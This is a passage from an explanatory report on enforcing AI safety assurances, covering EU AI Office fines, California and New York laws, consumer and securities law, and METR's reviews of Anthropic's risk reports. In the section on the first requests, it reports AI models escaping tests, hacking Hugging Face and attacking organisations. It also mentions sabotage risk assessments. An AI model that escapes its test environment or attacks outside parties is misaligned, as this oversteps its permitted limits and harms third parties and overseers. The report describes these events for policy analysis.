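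National authorities will mostly be the ones to check assurances about high-risk systems such as hiring software. Once the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, they will assess providers' claims that their exempt systems have not changed significantly. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, a company that gives a national authority misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is higher, at €15 million or 3 per cent. A provider that had broken the rules would therefore risk less by lying about it than by admitting it, if it expected to be believed.

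### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August.

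More than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, received a request. Virkkunen said about ten, the developers of the most advanced models, had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright and training data (quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models already on the market. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training summary and had not joined the informal talks.

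Virkkunen added that the Commission had sent the companies guidance on how outsiders should evaluate a model. Unless the Commission publishes that guidance, other developers and the public can't tell whether it treats older models differently.

The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about a series of escapes. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during testing. In early November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. She said both had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO,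 *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall.

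These cases concern models that were still in testing, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This gives developers an assurance, but with an exception that appears in none of the Act's articles on enforcement. If the Commission opens proceedings, a court may eventually have to decide whether the exception is valid.

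The Commission has said much less about older models. It would not discuss particular versions when German journalists asked, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so outsiders don't know whether any request concerned a model released before August 2025. The same report says the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing the most advanced models. Those could also test older models, but the Commission has announced no plan to do so.

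### How firmly should the AI Office enforce?

Before the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaigners wrote to its leaders urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement.

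The main reason for caution is political. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. A large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar reaction. Dialogue also has a practical advantage, because a company that expects a fine for every gap will tell the regulator as little as it can.

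The AI Office is also small. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, 34 of them in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. If all 72 worked on the companies that received the first requests, there would be roughly two per company. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a research group, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

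Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which seems the right priority for a small team. Older models would then probably get the least attention, unless a complaint or an incident draws the Office to one.

Others can prompt it to act. Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own products have a legal right to complain about the model's provider, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can issue a formal alert about a systemic risk. A business that built its product on a 2024 model would often be the first to notice that a safeguard had disappeared. Before August 2027, however, it might have no infringement to complain about.

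### Penalties in California and New York

Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The same maximum applies to a failure to publish a required document or report an incident.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

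The ban covers false reports more readily than broken promises. Suppose a developer's framework says that it monitors every released model for misuse. In January 2027 it stops monitoring its 2025 model, and in March it tells customers that it monitors all its models as its framework requires. Stopping breached the framework, and the March statement was false. But the original promise was not false if the developer meant to keep it when making it. If the developer had changed its framework before it stopped monitoring, and had said nothing in March, it would probably have broken neither the ban nor the duty to follow its framework, so long as it published a justification in time.

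Under the terms Governor Hochul announced when she signed New York's RAISE Act, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

These amounts would deter a large developer only if it cared more about outsiders' reactions than about the penalty. In the earlier example, a developer saved $20 million by skipping a test it had promised to run. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, a $1 million penalty would not change that decision unless a court counted at least 20 separate violations. Under the EU rules, a company with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, so a 2 per cent chance of that fine would outweigh a saving of €20 million. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, the chance would need to be about 17 per cent.

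False assurances are also harder to detect in the American states. Kwon and Casper found that neither law has an independent way to verify what developers report. California receives summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying test data. California's enforcement is also hard to see. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

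### False statements to customers

General consumer law can also apply to a broken assurance. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive and unfair business practices, and it has treated companies' published policies as promises. Its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course, involved a policy change similar to a change of safety framework. Gateway had promised not to pass on customers' personal information without their consent, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC alleged that applying the change to earlier customers was unfair, and Gateway settled.

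By the same reasoning, a developer might act unfairly if it sold a model with a promise of continued testing and then dropped the promise for people who had already built on the model. But the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid. A developer's customers can often switch to another model, whereas Gateway's could not take their information back. Gateway gave up only $4,608. A first case usually ends in an order restricting the company's conduct, and the large penalties come if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching an order from 2012.

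EU consumer law fits more closely in one respect. Under its directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has said it is bound by. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. A promise to "keep the same filters on this model until we retire it" could qualify, but a promise to "continue to take safety seriously" is too vague. It is doubtful that a company's own safety framework counts as a code of conduct, because the rule was written with industry codes in mind.

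### False statements to investors

Securities law gives investors a stronger claim than customers have, and AI developers have begun to put safety statements in documents it covers. In November 2026 Anthropic amended the registration statement that American law requires before its planned sale of shares to the public. The company stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

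Three months earlier, Anthropic had been more cautious. In its August Risk Report, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Investors who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company if the registration statement was materially untrue or left out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Statements about the future or matters of judgement are harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that an opinion the company sincerely holds is not an untrue statement of fact, but that it can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. Anthropic's explanation of the basis for its conclusion helps reduce this risk.

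This liability pushes companies to admit risks, which is useful to the public, but it is less effective at holding them to a specific promise about an older model. Investors would have to show that the promise mattered to the value of the shares and that they lost money, and a registration statement seldom describes the safeguards on one model from last year. Customers who relied on the promise and people harmed by the model have no claim under these rules.

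Once a company's shares are trading, US securities-fraud law also covers what it tells the market elsewhere, including in a blog post or a Risk Report. For those statements, investors have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

### What METR could see

The most thorough outside reviews of a developer's safety claims have come from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, and have concerned Anthropic. METR published the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both already on sale, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It gave METR its draft report with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the public version hid anything important. METR acknowledged that its method would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

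The next review, which METR published in May 2026, was more critical. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used AI. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and wording, and because people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

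Much of the evidence in that report was not public, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. In an update to the review, METR said it had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic and had not assessed whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

METR had better access for its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said the company's August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

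Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of data they cannot see, which is still much better than having to trust Anthropic's. METR's disagreement with the August report suggests that the review was more than a formality. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its filing that it had met the threshold, but it gave its own reasons and did not say that METR had persuaded it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed a good deal it did not have to, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

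### What a reviewer would need for an older model

These reviews test an argument about risk at one moment. To check a promise about an earlier model, a reviewer has to compare two moments. Anthropic promises, for example, that its ASL-3 protections will stay at least as robust as they were. Somebody checking that promise for a model released in 2025 would need:

- the filters and their settings as they were at release, along with the tests that Anthropic ran on them;
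- the same filters now, and a way to run the same tests;
- a list of the customers exempt from the filters at each date;
- proof that the model customers reach today is the one that Anthropic identifies.

METR could not answer any of this from staff surveys and measures of research speed, which made up much of its evidence. It would not need Anthropic's most sensitive secrets to do the comparison. Competitors would learn little from the list about how to train a better model, so a developer would have weaker grounds for redacting the results, although a filter's exact settings could help someone evade it.

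The AI Office could demand everything on the list for a model subject to the Act's duties. METR can see only what a developer agrees to share, and a developer that expects an embarrassing answer can decline. No public review has yet checked whether a developer kept a promise about a particular older model.

### Employees who know

An employee will often be the first to know that a developer has stopped monitoring an old model or misdated its release. The AI Office runs a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool and treats submissions to both as confidential (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The AI Act also extends the EU's general protection against retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act.

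California's protection in SB 53 is narrower. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may tell the authorities, or certain people inside the company, that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and keep the person who made the report informed about their response.

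A salesperson who knows that the first customer received a model in September, not July, would probably fall outside that definition. California's general labour law would still protect them if they reported a suspected breach of law to the authorities. But that law would not protect an employee who revealed that the company had broken a voluntary promise about an older model, since no law requires the company to keep that promise.

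Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026, though New York's general labour law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. An EU employee who reports before August 2027 that an exempt model lacks safeguards faces a similar difficulty to the Californian employee, because the provider may not be breaking any rule yet.

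### When a government breaks its word

A developer has good protection against a fine that contradicts an assurance. In the EU, it can see the Commission's evidence, has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, and can ask the Court of Justice to cancel the fine by arguing that it followed published guidelines. In California, the Attorney General has to persuade a judge, and the developer can argue that it relied on official advice.

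A provider has much weaker protection if an assurance is withdrawn before any enforcement action. If the Commission withdrew its guidance on retraining older models, a provider could not normally ask a court to restore it, because EU courts review measures that have binding legal effects, and the guidance has none. The provider would have to pay to comply or wait for the Commission to act against it. It could claim damages from the EU, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, and changing a non-binding document will rarely amount to that.

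A private assurance is even harder to enforce. If the Commission had broken its early, unpublished offer of leniency to companies that signed the code of practice, a company established in the EU could have complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration. The Ombudsman can publish criticism but cannot order the Commission to do anything.

The largest American developers have another means of pressure, because their government may threaten trade measures on their behalf. A small European provider that relied on the same guidance has no such backing. In practice, this makes assurances to American companies somewhat more reliable and the Commission's assurances to the public about enforcement somewhat less reliable.

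### Which assurances have a checker and a penalty?

| Assurance | Who can check it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| A provider tells the AI Office that its model reached the EU market before August 2025 | The AI Office, using the provider's records | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| A provider's commitment that the Commission has made binding | The AI Office | Probably the same |
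| A developer's promise in its framework under SB 53 | California's Attorney General, usually after a leak or complaint | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A developer's promise in a separate voluntary policy | Reviewers whom the developer invites | No fixed penalty, unless it also makes a false statement |
| The Commission's guidelines on older models | EU courts, once the Commission acts against a provider | The fine, if a court cancels it |
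| A date written into a statute | Anyone, because a change is public | Usually nothing |
| An official's private or spoken assurance | Nobody, unless someone kept a record | Nothing |

The first two have both a checker and a penalty large enough to matter. The promise in a California framework carries a penalty, but nobody checks it regularly. The voluntary policy is checked occasionally but has no penalty of its own, and private assurances have neither a checker nor a penalty.

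SB 53 still partly covers a promise about an older model that appears only in a developer's voluntary policy. The law's ban on false statements applies to what the developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, so the developer would risk a penalty if it kept publishing the promise after it had stopped following it.
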